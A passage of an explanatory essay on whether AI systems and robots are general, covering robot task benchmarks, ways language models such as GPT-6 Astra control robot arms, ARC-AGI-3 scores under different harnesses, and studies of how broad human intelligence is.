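| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob | Push open a self-closing door | **Pull open a self-closing door and go through** |
| Laundry | **Fold an inside-out T-shirt** | **Turn a sock inside out** | Hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | **Clean a window** | **Make a peanut butter sandwich** | **Use a key** |
| Fingertips | Roll up a pair of socks | **Use a dog poo bag** | Peel an orange by hand |
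| Water | **Wipe a counter** | **Wash peanut butter off its own gripper** | **Wash a greasy pan** |

Holson had chosen tasks he thought would defeat existing methods. He expected spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, for example, and turning a sock to require a hand with many fingers. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints a passage, evidently by Holson, admitting that he was wrong. The robots had managed with cameras and simple two-fingered grippers.

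The robots were not very reliable, however. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an average success rate of 52 per cent, and Understanding AI reports that almost all the tasks took the robots four to ten times as long as they would take a person. The task with the key was also easier than the original, because the robot picked the key up from a table instead of sorting through a key ring in its gripper.

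The company also trained its model on each task, usually with less than nine hours of recordings. For the sock task, it used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours. As with AlphaZero, the method covered all ten tasks, but each needed its own training, so these results don't show that one network could do ten new tasks.

Physical Intelligence also gave the same task training to a vision-language model with no earlier robot training. That model succeeded at none of the tasks and completed 9 per cent of the work on average, compared with 72 per cent for the robot model. Training on other tasks made the new ones much easier to learn, which is strong evidence of transfer.

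By April 2026, a single network, π0.7, could make a sandwich, turn a shirt the right way out and drive through a door, nearly as well as models specialised for each task. π0.7 had trained on these tasks, so they were no longer new to it, but it was broader than any of the specialists.

In January, Holson had set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, putting on a duvet cover, turning to page 67 of a paperback, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. He also asked for a robot to clean up a ketchup spill without leaving residue, because some readers suspected the earlier robots had waved a sponge around without cleaning much.

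Around the start of September 2026, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new tasks. This is only weak evidence that robots can't do them, because companies may not have tried. π0.7 can already do part of one task, taking the old bag out of a kitchen bin and putting in a new one. In Holson's version, the robot must also carry the rubbish through a door, down some steps and through a gate, then pull the outdoor bin to the kerb.

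### Would more data be enough?

Physical Intelligence thinks that robots mainly lack data. People have written a great deal about mathematics, but almost nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan, since everyone knows how and few could put it into words. On this view, Moravec's paradox results largely from what the web happens to contain. The company hopes to record enough different tasks that each new one needs little or no extra data.

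The cost depends on how many hours of recordings each new task needs. At eight hours a task, 1,000 tasks would take 8,000 hours, or about four years' work for one full-time operator. A company could easily pay for that. But if every new lock, appliance or box of tablets also needs its own recordings, the work will never end. More data will make robots broad only if the amount needed for each new thing keeps falling.

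The website Second Thoughts doubts that enough data will be easy to get. Language models could learn from the web and a large share of all the books ever written, but there is no comparable record of physical work. The site suggests that robots will need to learn efficiently and adapt on the job. This is an objection to relying on quantity alone, and the method might still work if somebody found a source of data that was easier to collect, such as spoken coaching or videos of people.

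Others, including Rodney Brooks, think the approach itself is wrong, or at least incomplete. Holson argued in 2025 that engineers would have to invent new techniques to make robots truly general-purpose. One of his reasons was that an operator who steers a robot usually can't feel what it touches, and the robot itself has little or no sense of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, according to Second Thoughts. If the recordings contain no information about touch, collecting more of them won't supply it.

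So far, the results favour Physical Intelligence on short tasks that a robot can do by sight. Varied practice helped with new tasks, and Holson was wrong that several tasks needed touch or better hands. But a robot that succeeds half the time at a tenth of human speed might still need touch to become fast and reliable. The data view would be weaker if reliability stopped improving while companies kept adding varied recordings, and stronger if new tasks came to need minutes of data instead of hours.

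Longer jobs may also need long-term planning. The air-fryer test and similar tests took at most five minutes, whereas a person can spend an afternoon assembling a bed. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robot companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes, and that he expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-term planning. According to Understanding AI, the work may not divide so neatly, because people often change the plan when they learn something halfway through a step.

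## Does a robot become broad when a language model controls it?

A robot connected to a language model can follow a much wider range of instructions and make many more plans, but it gains much less skill with its hands. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a test from November 2026 in which the best model played a toy piano with a simulated humanoid but couldn't get a single item of laundry into a washing machine.

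### Language models are broad but uneven

Deep Blue and AlphaGo were narrow, but the leading language models of 2026 are not, although people often say that all present AI is narrow. OpenAI released one of these models, GPT-6 Astra, in September. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, OpenAI's videos show Astra formatting legal documents, finding its way around a government website and building a 3D model of a car's transmission.

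Astra can also play games. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that an enthusiast had it play through Portal, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms. MuZero needed a new training run for each game, whereas the enthusiast only had to connect Astra to Portal. However, Astra's training data may have included some of the published solutions to Portal's puzzles.

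ARC-AGI-3 is a better test because its games are unfamiliar. It comes from ARC Prize, the organisation that produced the later versions of Chollet's puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. People could solve every game, though not everyone solved them all. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A model scores 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

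The best model scored about 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same conditions (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

The same page also gives Astra a score of 99.9 per cent, achieved with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. On ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7 per cent on this harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". It seems to have lost most of its marks on the standard harness because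 it couldn't retain what it had worked out.

The higher score is real, but it isn't comparable with the 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW made this comparison in its launch coverage, as it admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already shown how much memory matters by changing the same two settings for GPT-5.6.

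ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's measure of learning than his earlier puzzles were, because it measures how much experience a player needs. On the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. But the test counts only experience within the game, while Chollet's formula would also include what Astra learned in training. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

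OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that the company has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But a model can be broad without being good at everything. Google's later model, Gemini 4 Carbon, came first in four of the nine tests in one widely used set but fell behind rivals at programming, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). It also led a test of recalling facts without making them up, but scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

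### Ways to connect a model to a robot

Engineers have used language models to control robots since before ChatGPT. In April 2022, researchers at Google released SayCan, in which a language model broke a job into steps and other programs carried them out. If the job was to clean up a spill, for example, the first step was to fetch a rag.

A language model can also write a program for the robot, train a controller for it, or directly choose each position of the gripper, but each method loses some information.

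| The model's role | What it produces | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Short commands, such as "put the red cup on the plate" | The skill doesn't receive the reason for the command, and the planner gets little information about what happened during the movement |
| Coder | A program that directs the robot | While the program runs, the robot can respond only to events the program allows for |
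| Engineer | A trained controller | The controller has none of the model's general knowledge, except where it affected the training |
| Driver | One gripper position after another | The model may miss what happens while it is thinking, and usually gets no sense of touch |

### A planner with fixed skills

The planner arrangement has had the most careful test on a real robot. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) connected a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to a robot arm with two existing skills, which they didn't train further. One was π0.5, a vision-language-action model and a predecessor of π0.7. The other was TiPToP, a program that finds an object, calculates how to grasp it and plans a path for the arm.

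Suppose somebody asks the robot to put a doll in a basket, and the doll is under a box:

1. The language model asks for a camera image and a list of visible objects. The doll isn't among them.
2. It infers that the doll may be under the box and has the arm move the box away.
3. It asks for a new image, which shows the doll.
4. It tells the grasping program to pick up the doll. A sensor in the gripper checks whether the gripper is holding anything, and the model checks the image to see whether it is the doll.
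5. If the grasp has failed, the model tries again or switches to π0.5. Otherwise it has the arm put the doll in the basket.

Galanti and colleagues tested the robot five times on each of 30 tabletop tasks. They compared this system with each skill working alone on the full instruction. The table gives success rates for some kinds of task and for all 30.

| Kind of task | π0.5 alone | TiPToP alone | With the language model |
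|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pick and place | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| World knowledge ("something you would put in ratatouille") | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Several steps | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Obstacles and hazards | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Remembering an earlier scene or demonstration | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All 30 tasks | 16.7% | 48.7% | 97.3% |

π0.5 mostly failed by going for the wrong object. It could pick up an aubergine when asked for one, but not when asked for something that goes in ratatouille. Galanti and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like a lack of physical skill is really a failure to use the skill a robot already has.

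This is probably right, but the comparison with π0.5 exaggerates the language model's contribution, because the full system could also use the grasping program. TiPToP managed 90 per cent of the world-knowledge tasks without the planner, partly because it uses another vision-language model to identify objects. The tasks that involved obstacles, memory or several steps are better evidence for the planner, because each skill did badly on them alone.

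People also did some of the planning. They gave the model written instructions to move a likely obstacle aside if it can't see the target, to record where objects are if it must later put them back, and to keep a numbered list of demonstrated moves. These strategies are general, but they closely fit several of the test tasks, so success on those tasks is weaker evidence that the model could have worked out what to do by itself.

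Galanti and colleagues also ran a larger test in simulation, in which they changed the objects, positions and goals. The average success rate rose from 12.8 per cent for π0.5 alone to 53.3 per cent with the planner and extra tools. They tried nine language models as planners, and the lowest success rate was 44.3 per cent. These results suggest that checking and retrying mattered more than having the best model, and that better planning couldn't make up for everything the arm did badly.

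### Writing the robot's program

A coder can pass on what it learns as a program. In one part of RLE-BENCH, the simulated tests by Ma and colleagues, a language model practised kitchen tasks and wrote a set of tools and a manual. New copies of the model, with no other record of the practice, then used the tools and manual for a new task in unfamiliar kitchens. For example, the first copy might practise sorting dishes and stacking bowls in a sink, and the later copies might have to clear away leftovers.

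Astra scored 86.2 out of 100 on this part and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 15.4, with partial credit for completing some of the stages. Astra's tools and manual evidently helped it with tasks it had not practised, which is a kind of transfer.

The November test that Laurente-Ticong describes required more skill with the hands. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had nine models write code for a simulated Unitree G1 while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model practiced each of ten household and industrial tasks five times, then attempted them with the rooms and lighting changed.

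The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack. Whenever they put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers.

We can't tell from these results whether the hands or the models caused the failures. A skilled person could settle the question by trying to load the dishwasher with the same simulated hands, by teleoperation.

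### Training a controller

Some language models can now do a fair amount of the engineering behind a dancing robot. Ma and colleagues gave 11 models a simulator, training software and recorded movements already fitted to the G1. Each model had four hours and one graphics processor per recording to produce a controller for each of five 20-second recordings: a dance, a fight, a fall and recovery, a run and a sprint. The researchers then tested the controllers by changing the physics, adding sensor errors and pushing the robot.

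Averaged over the five recordings, Astra's controllers scored 78.9 out of 100 and kept the robot upright for almost 99 per cent of the movement. GPT-5.6 Terra's controllers scored 13.2 and kept it upright for 27 per cent. These averages don't show how well either model did on the dance alone.

Astra is broad enough to train a controller for dancing and then do something completely different. But the dancing controller, like the one for waving, gets no camera images. If somebody walks in front of the robot, the controller can't get instructions from Astra, because Astra isn't involved while the robot dances.

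An engineer also has to anticipate the conditions the robot will meet. Ma and colleagues also had the models train vision-language-action networks. When the final test was like the practice test, scores on the two were within 5 points of each other. When the final test included disturbances that the models hadn't seen, scores fell by 19 points in one simulator and 41 in another. Several models had invented their own disturbances for practice, but none closed the gap.

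Their engineering was uneven in other ways too. When asked to design a wheeled base that could carry any of three robot arms, none of the 11 models earned any credit for static stability.

### Astra and the robot arm

OpenAI didn't design Astra to interact with the physical world, but Astra can paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm, Hindustan Times reports. According to Understanding Robots, an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap arm, some brushes and a picture to copy, and the result was very good after five iterations. Astra chose where to put the brush and tracked its progress through a camera.

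The painting is a single demonstration that an employee of the company chose to publish, so repeated trials are better evidence. According to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 out of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 out of 20. An arm that is a centimetre off can still drop a block into a bowl, but the puzzle piece has to line up with the recess.

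Astra controls an arm by choosing where the gripper should go, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles. This way, it briefly led the robot-control benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. But it often has to pause for seconds between movements. In another experiment, Astra tried to control a walking four-legged robot directly, with 50 commands a second, and lasted only 5 seconds because it couldn't respond fast enough.

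### Which part is broad?

A robot and a language model together can be broader than the robot was before. The language model is broad with or without a robot, but a controller that follows one dance is narrow even if a language model trained it.

Galanti and colleagues' robot could look away while somebody shuffled the objects on the table, and then put them all back. Neither of its skills was enough for this alone, and a language model without an arm can't move anything. Installing a chess program in a self-driving car is different, because neither program uses the other.

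But the planner can only combine movements the robot can already make. Suppose a robot can pick things up, put them down and push them. A planner could use these skills to tidy a desk, sort the recycling or lay a table, but no sequence of them will tie a shoelace. If engineers added a reliable way of tying knots, the robot could also do up parcels and tie back curtains, because the planner already has information about when people do these things.

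The robot may also become better at learning. 虎嗅网 reports that a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University recorded a person doing a new task and gave Astra the video, and the arm then did the task on the first attempt. This is a single success, and trials on many different tasks would be needed to show how often Astra can learn this way.

### Can we separate planning from movement?

Some people expect robots to become broad as soon as they have enough reliable physical skills. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, argues in Hindustan Times that the AI needed to chain those skills into complex tasks will already exist by then. He predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

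Galanti and colleagues' results support part of this view. A calculation shows why checking each step helps so much. If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. If the planner notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the whole job succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

This depends on noticing the failure and being able to undo it. Two of the system's four failures in 150 attempts happened because it wrongly concluded that it had succeeded. Some mistakes are also permanent, so a planner can't fix them by trying again. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once.

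The planner can also be too slow to control a robot's every movement. The enthusiast's software paused Portal whenever Astra was thinking, but a robot's surroundings can't be paused. If the planner takes two seconds to think, a controller that corrects the robot's balance 50 times a second has to make 100 corrections in that time. A faster program therefore has to make some decisions, even if it has much less knowledge.

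How engineers divide the work between the model and the software can greatly affect a robot's performance. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. New software let Astra adjust the speed of the arms and send several commands in one response. The same model then succeeded in all 10 attempts and typically took 4 minutes.

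A planner also needs information about what the robot's body can do. Pressing a box between the palms is a sensible plan for a robot with poor fingers, though a person might pick the box up by its edges. Sometimes a robot has to move something to find out what to do next. Ma and colleagues included a task in which a robot with no force sensor must work out which quarter of a sealed box contains a weight. The model has to choose each push based on how the box has moved so far, so a planner that received only a report of whether each push succeeded would have very little information to use.

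## What is the evidence that human intelligence is broad?

The main evidence that human intelligence is broad is that people do many things evolution can't have prepared them for. If Anyone Builds It compares people with two animals. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea's surface, but neither could survive doing what the other does. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale, in machines they designed.

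People design aircraft and submarines, but their ancestors never flew or visited the deep sea, so they can't have evolved special abilities for designing either. People must therefore have abilities that also work on problems their ancestors never faced.

The range of things people have done, from designing aircraft and building skyscrapers to writing symphonies and landing on the moon, is evidence that human intelligence is broad. One or two inventions might be lucky side effects of narrow instincts. For example, an instinct for throwing stones might happen to help with designing aircraft. But it would take an extraordinary number of coincidences to explain every invention this way.

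The argument doesn't show how broad human intelligence is, though. We hear about submarines because somebody managed to build one, but nobody can list the problems that people have never thought of. (The next section discusses the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that human intelligence isn't general at all.) Thousands of people also work on each new airliner, so the argument may be better evidence about societies than about any one person. And it leaves open whether people are born with this breadth or get it from their teachers.

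### How quickly people learn new games

Unfamiliar video games are a convenient test of how well people learn, because an experimenter can hide the rules and count how many actions each player needs. ARC-AGI-3 works this way, and psychologists have run similar experiments for years.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tested 300 people on 90 simple games. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, or a few minutes of play. In one game, Bait, the player has to push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit. The typical player won all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps. DDQN, a program that learns by trial and error and starts with no knowledge of games, took 250,000 steps to win the first two levels and still hadn't won the rest after a million.

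Tsividis and colleagues scored each player with this formula:

efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

Suppose a person wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps, and a program wins two of them in 250,000. Multiplying the share of levels won by the number of levels won per step gives the person a score of 1 × 0.005, or 0.005, and the program a score of 0.4 × 0.000008, or 0.0000032. The person is nearly 1,600 times as efficient. In the experiment, people were more than 100 times as efficient as DDQN on 67 of the 90 games and more than 10,000 times as efficient on 22.

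DDQN's failures were partly due to how little knowledge it started with. Tsividis and colleagues also built a program called EMPA, which has built-in assumptions that the world contains objects, that some of them move with goals of their own, and that contact between two objects can have effects. It then looks for the set of rules that best explains what has happened so far. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. However, it was given a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to find them in a picture.

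Trial-and-error programs also need less practice than they once did. An earlier program, Agent57, needed 78 billion frames to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a program that did so in 390 million frames, or about 75 days. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reports a human-level overall score on 26 Atari games after two hours of play, although the program was worse than people at some of them. Machines therefore no longer always need far more practice than people to learn a game.

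Language models can learn some new games about as quickly as people. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with 32 adults who had lain in a brain scanner while learning games similar to those in the earlier experiment. The models took roughly as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. People won 75 per cent of the levels they tried, and the best model won 65 per cent.

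These two percentages are only roughly comparable because people had 60 seconds for each level and then moved on, whereas a model had to win twice in a row to continue. The models also received written hints about how such games usually work. People were better at using what they had learned, and typically needed 32 steps to win a level again, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some of the smaller models repeated the route that had worked the first time, even after describing a shorter one.

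Two other experiments from 2026 suggest very different gaps between people and models. For *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam. They gave 106 people two minutes on each of ten games. The best of seven models scored 8.5 per cent of the human median, although newer models have since replaced all seven.

This is good evidence that people can quickly learn games that test memory, planning, physical reasoning and other skills. But people design games for other people to enjoy, and these games come from lists of popular ones, which are unlikely to include games that most people couldn't learn.

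*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced 20 text games whose rules often contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't. At their best, the top human players averaged 84.3 points and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 80.1. Over all attempts, however, the model averaged 61.0 and the top players 53.5. The people tried more varied strategies and improved faster, gaining 7.3 points per attempt compared with the model's 5.2.

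Li and colleagues report human scores only for the top players, so a typical person may well have done worse than the model. People are no less broad as a result, but learning unfamiliar games quickly no longer distinguishes them from machines as clearly as it did in 2021.

People can also make sensible judgements about a game before they have played it. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 238 people the rules and empty boards of games from a set of 121, nearly all of them new to the participants. The participants estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw. For 78 of the games, the researchers could work out the result of perfect play, and that result accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in people's estimates.

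A simple model could explain most of these estimates. It simulates about six games in which players look only one move ahead and favour moves that help them win or block their opponent. People seem to use a quick, rough method that works on many different games. But the games were all variations on noughts and crosses, with different boards, numbers of moves and ways to win, so the experiment tested only a small part of human breadth.

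### What players already know

People learn new games quickly partly because the games aren't entirely new to them. A player who sees a key and a locked door can guess what to do before pressing a button.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this sort of knowledge helps. They made versions of a game with ladders, spikes, enemies, a key and a door, changing what the player could tell from the pictures but keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. In another version, the ladders needed an unusual sequence of key presses. For each version, they recruited 120 people to play.

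| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and ice creams for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| As in the fourth row, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
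| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden together | 20 minutes | 40 |

The last version was so hard that many people gave up, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay. Players' movements became almost random, and many said they could finish the game only by memorising it. If the 20-minute average leaves out the people who gave up, it is probably an underestimate.

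Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a learning program on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 inputs with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The program needed about 4 million in both cases, because it had no prior knowledge of robots or princesses to make the ordinary pictures useful. People were about 1,300 times as efficient as the program with ordinary pictures and about 600 times as efficient with unfamiliar ones. They kept some of their advantage because the unfamiliar pictures still showed distinct objects.

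Chollet's measure divides skill by prior knowledge as well as experience, so these results would look less impressive by that measure than by a simple count of inputs. But the most useful prior knowledge in the experiment was very general. Knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that things which look alike behave alike, helped people more than knowing what spikes do. Babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and begin to group things by similarity at three to five months. This knowledge is also useful in a kitchen or a forest, and it may be one reason people can learn so many different things.

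Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, a robot could either walk to a princess, which ended the game, or find rewards hidden elsewhere. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### The *g* factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in tests as different as vocabulary, mental arithmetic and rotating shapes in the mind. Psychologists can summarise these correlations with a single number for each person, called *g*. *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences in people's scores on a varied set of tests.

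This may sound like direct evidence that human intelligence is broad, but *g* describes differences between people. The correlation between two tests is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are a person's scores on the two tests, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages for the group. The formula uses only the distance between each score and the average. If everybody lost 20 points on the first test, the average would also fall by 20 and the correlation would stay the same. So a group that does badly at everything can still have a high correlation between its scores.

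Suppose we test three dancing robots that differ only in their batteries:

| Robot's battery | Spinning | Jumping | Waving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| New | 80 | 70 | 90 |

The correlation between any two of these skills is 1, the highest possible. Battery quality explains all the differences between the robots, so they have a stronger general factor than people do, even though none of them can pour a glass of water. If we put a new battery in every robot, they would all get the scores in the bottom row. Two of them would have improved at every skill in the table, but there would be no differences left for a general factor to explain.

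In people, *g* suggests that performance on different mental tasks has some common causes. One could be a general mental ability, which would help explain human breadth. But good health and schooling could also raise scores on many tests at once, and each test may use several smaller abilities that other tests also use. We have to test other animals to find out whether human intelligence is broader than theirs.

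### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

If people's larger brains improved memory, learning and reasoning in general, we would expect people to do better than apes at every kind of mental task. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this idea on 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.

All of them did the same 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as choosing the larger of two quantities or tracking a hidden reward. The other six were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. The table gives the share of correct responses for both groups of tasks and for some individual tasks.

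| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a hidden reward that changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what somebody was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

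The children's lead was mainly social. They were no better overall than the chimpanzees at physical tasks, and much worse at using the stick, though each child and ape had only one try at that. The largest difference was in learning from a demonstration. (We can't compare the percentages for different tasks, because guessing would give a fairly good score on some of them and not on others.)

Herrmann and colleagues admit that the results could be interpreted another way. The children did better than the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, so people may be especially good at working out hidden causes of all kinds, including the thoughts and intentions that explain what other people do.

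The tests may also be too crude to show real differences in physical reasoning. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on the tests as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens matched apes on a comparable set. If such different animals get similar scores, we shouldn't conclude much from children and chimpanzees doing so too.

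The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a ten-year-old child would presumably have done far better than the two-year-olds did. The experiment compared apes with children who had not yet started school or learned to read or count on paper.

### Learning from others and working things out alone

Herrmann and colleagues think that children's social skills explain much of what adults can do. Children learn language, tool use and later mathematics from other people, and each of these helps them learn more. On this view, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. Nobody can ethically test this prediction, but the view would explain how a fairly small difference in physical reasoning at age two could become enormous in adults.

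However, people can't learn everything from others, because somebody had to make the first bow and work out the first proof. Children can solve some problems without being shown how. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* turned 12 ways in which wild apes use tools into games for children. In one, a child had two minutes to get balls of Play-Doh out of a tube, which was possible by prodding them with a stick.

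This shows that children can invent uses for tools on their own. But wild apes use tools in the same ways, so it doesn't show that children reason better than apes. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* mentions more relevant experiments, in which children were more willing than chimpanzees to switch from a solution they had learned to a more efficient one. This might mean that people are more flexible at solving problems in general, although most research of this kind has involved children from Western, industrialised societies.

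Social learning may also have helped individual reasoning to evolve. An animal that can learn from others benefits more from a good memory and self-control, which it can also use when alone. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* by comparing Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. Both groups lived in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems by themselves, as the theory predicts, though two species are a very small sample.

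The experiments with new games involve both kinds of learning. Nobody told the players the rules, so they had to work them out, but they had grown up among people who use keys and climb ladders. We can't tell from these results how much each kind of learning contributed to their success.

### Chess lessons and school marks

If people had one general ability that grew stronger with exercise, practising chess might make them better at mathematics or remembering names. Psychologists call it *far transfer* when learning in one domain helps in another that is only loosely related, and *near transfer* when the domains are closely related, such as algebra and geometry.

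Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, describe a combined analysis of 332 samples with almost 22,000 participants. It covered memory exercises, video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. Before any corrections, the average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations, which equals less than 2 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15.

Even this small effect disappeared after two corrections. The first was to count only studies in which the comparison group also did something engaging, such as learning another skill, so that both groups had reason to expect an improvement. The second was to adjust for journals being more likely to publish positive results. The average effect was then 0.00, although near transfer was real.

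Sala and Gobet (2017) acknowledge in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players and musicians seem to be more intelligent than average. But intelligent children may be more likely to take up chess or keep playing it. When they analysed experiments on chess and music lessons, the better-designed experiments found smaller benefits.

In 2019, a more optimistic group of 48 researchers argued that types of training differ and should have different effects, which suggests that an overall average could hide a method that works. Gobet and Sala reply that results vary no more between types of training than expected by chance. Their reply seems right for the methods with many studies, but their corrected figure for chess comes from only three samples.

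A mind can be broad even if far transfer is weak, because learning many things doesn't require each one to help with the others. Suppose a woman spends 300 hours learning chess and then 300 hours learning to swim. If there is no far transfer, knowing chess won't help her learn to swim any faster, but she will still be able to do both. A chess program that trained for another 300 hours would still only play chess.

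The training studies also leave out most of what people have in common. They test whether a few weeks of practice improve on abilities the participants already have, including language and a basic understanding of objects. Finding out how much these abilities help with everything else would require comparing people who have them with people who don't. The experiment with disguised video games is closer to that comparison, and it found a large effect.

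Some skills are useful in many domains without making anyone more intelligent. A woman who can read can study law, chemistry or plumbing from a book. Reading gives her access to what other people know, even if it hasn't strengthened her memory or reasoning.

Weak far transfer does limit how much any one person can learn. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total. If each trade takes 4,000 hours to learn and nothing carries over, she could learn at most 20 trades, and learning all 20 would leave no time to practise any of them.

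### One person and a whole society

A society can do far more than any of its members because people divide the work. Suppose a town needs 500 trades and has 1,000 adults who each know five. If their knowledge is spread evenly, ten people know each trade, so the town can do all 500 even though each person knows only 1 per cent of them.

Writing and tools extend this further. An engineer can use a formula discovered centuries ago, and a pilot can fly an aircraft that she couldn't build. The falcon and whale argument is therefore mainly about societies. One person with no tools, books or help couldn't build a submarine, so she couldn't dive as deep as a whale.

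But a society can take up trades that didn't exist a generation ago because ordinary individuals can learn them. A farmer's daughter can become a diver, a pilot or an accountant if somebody teaches her. Bees also divide the work of the hive, yet no bee can learn to build dams.

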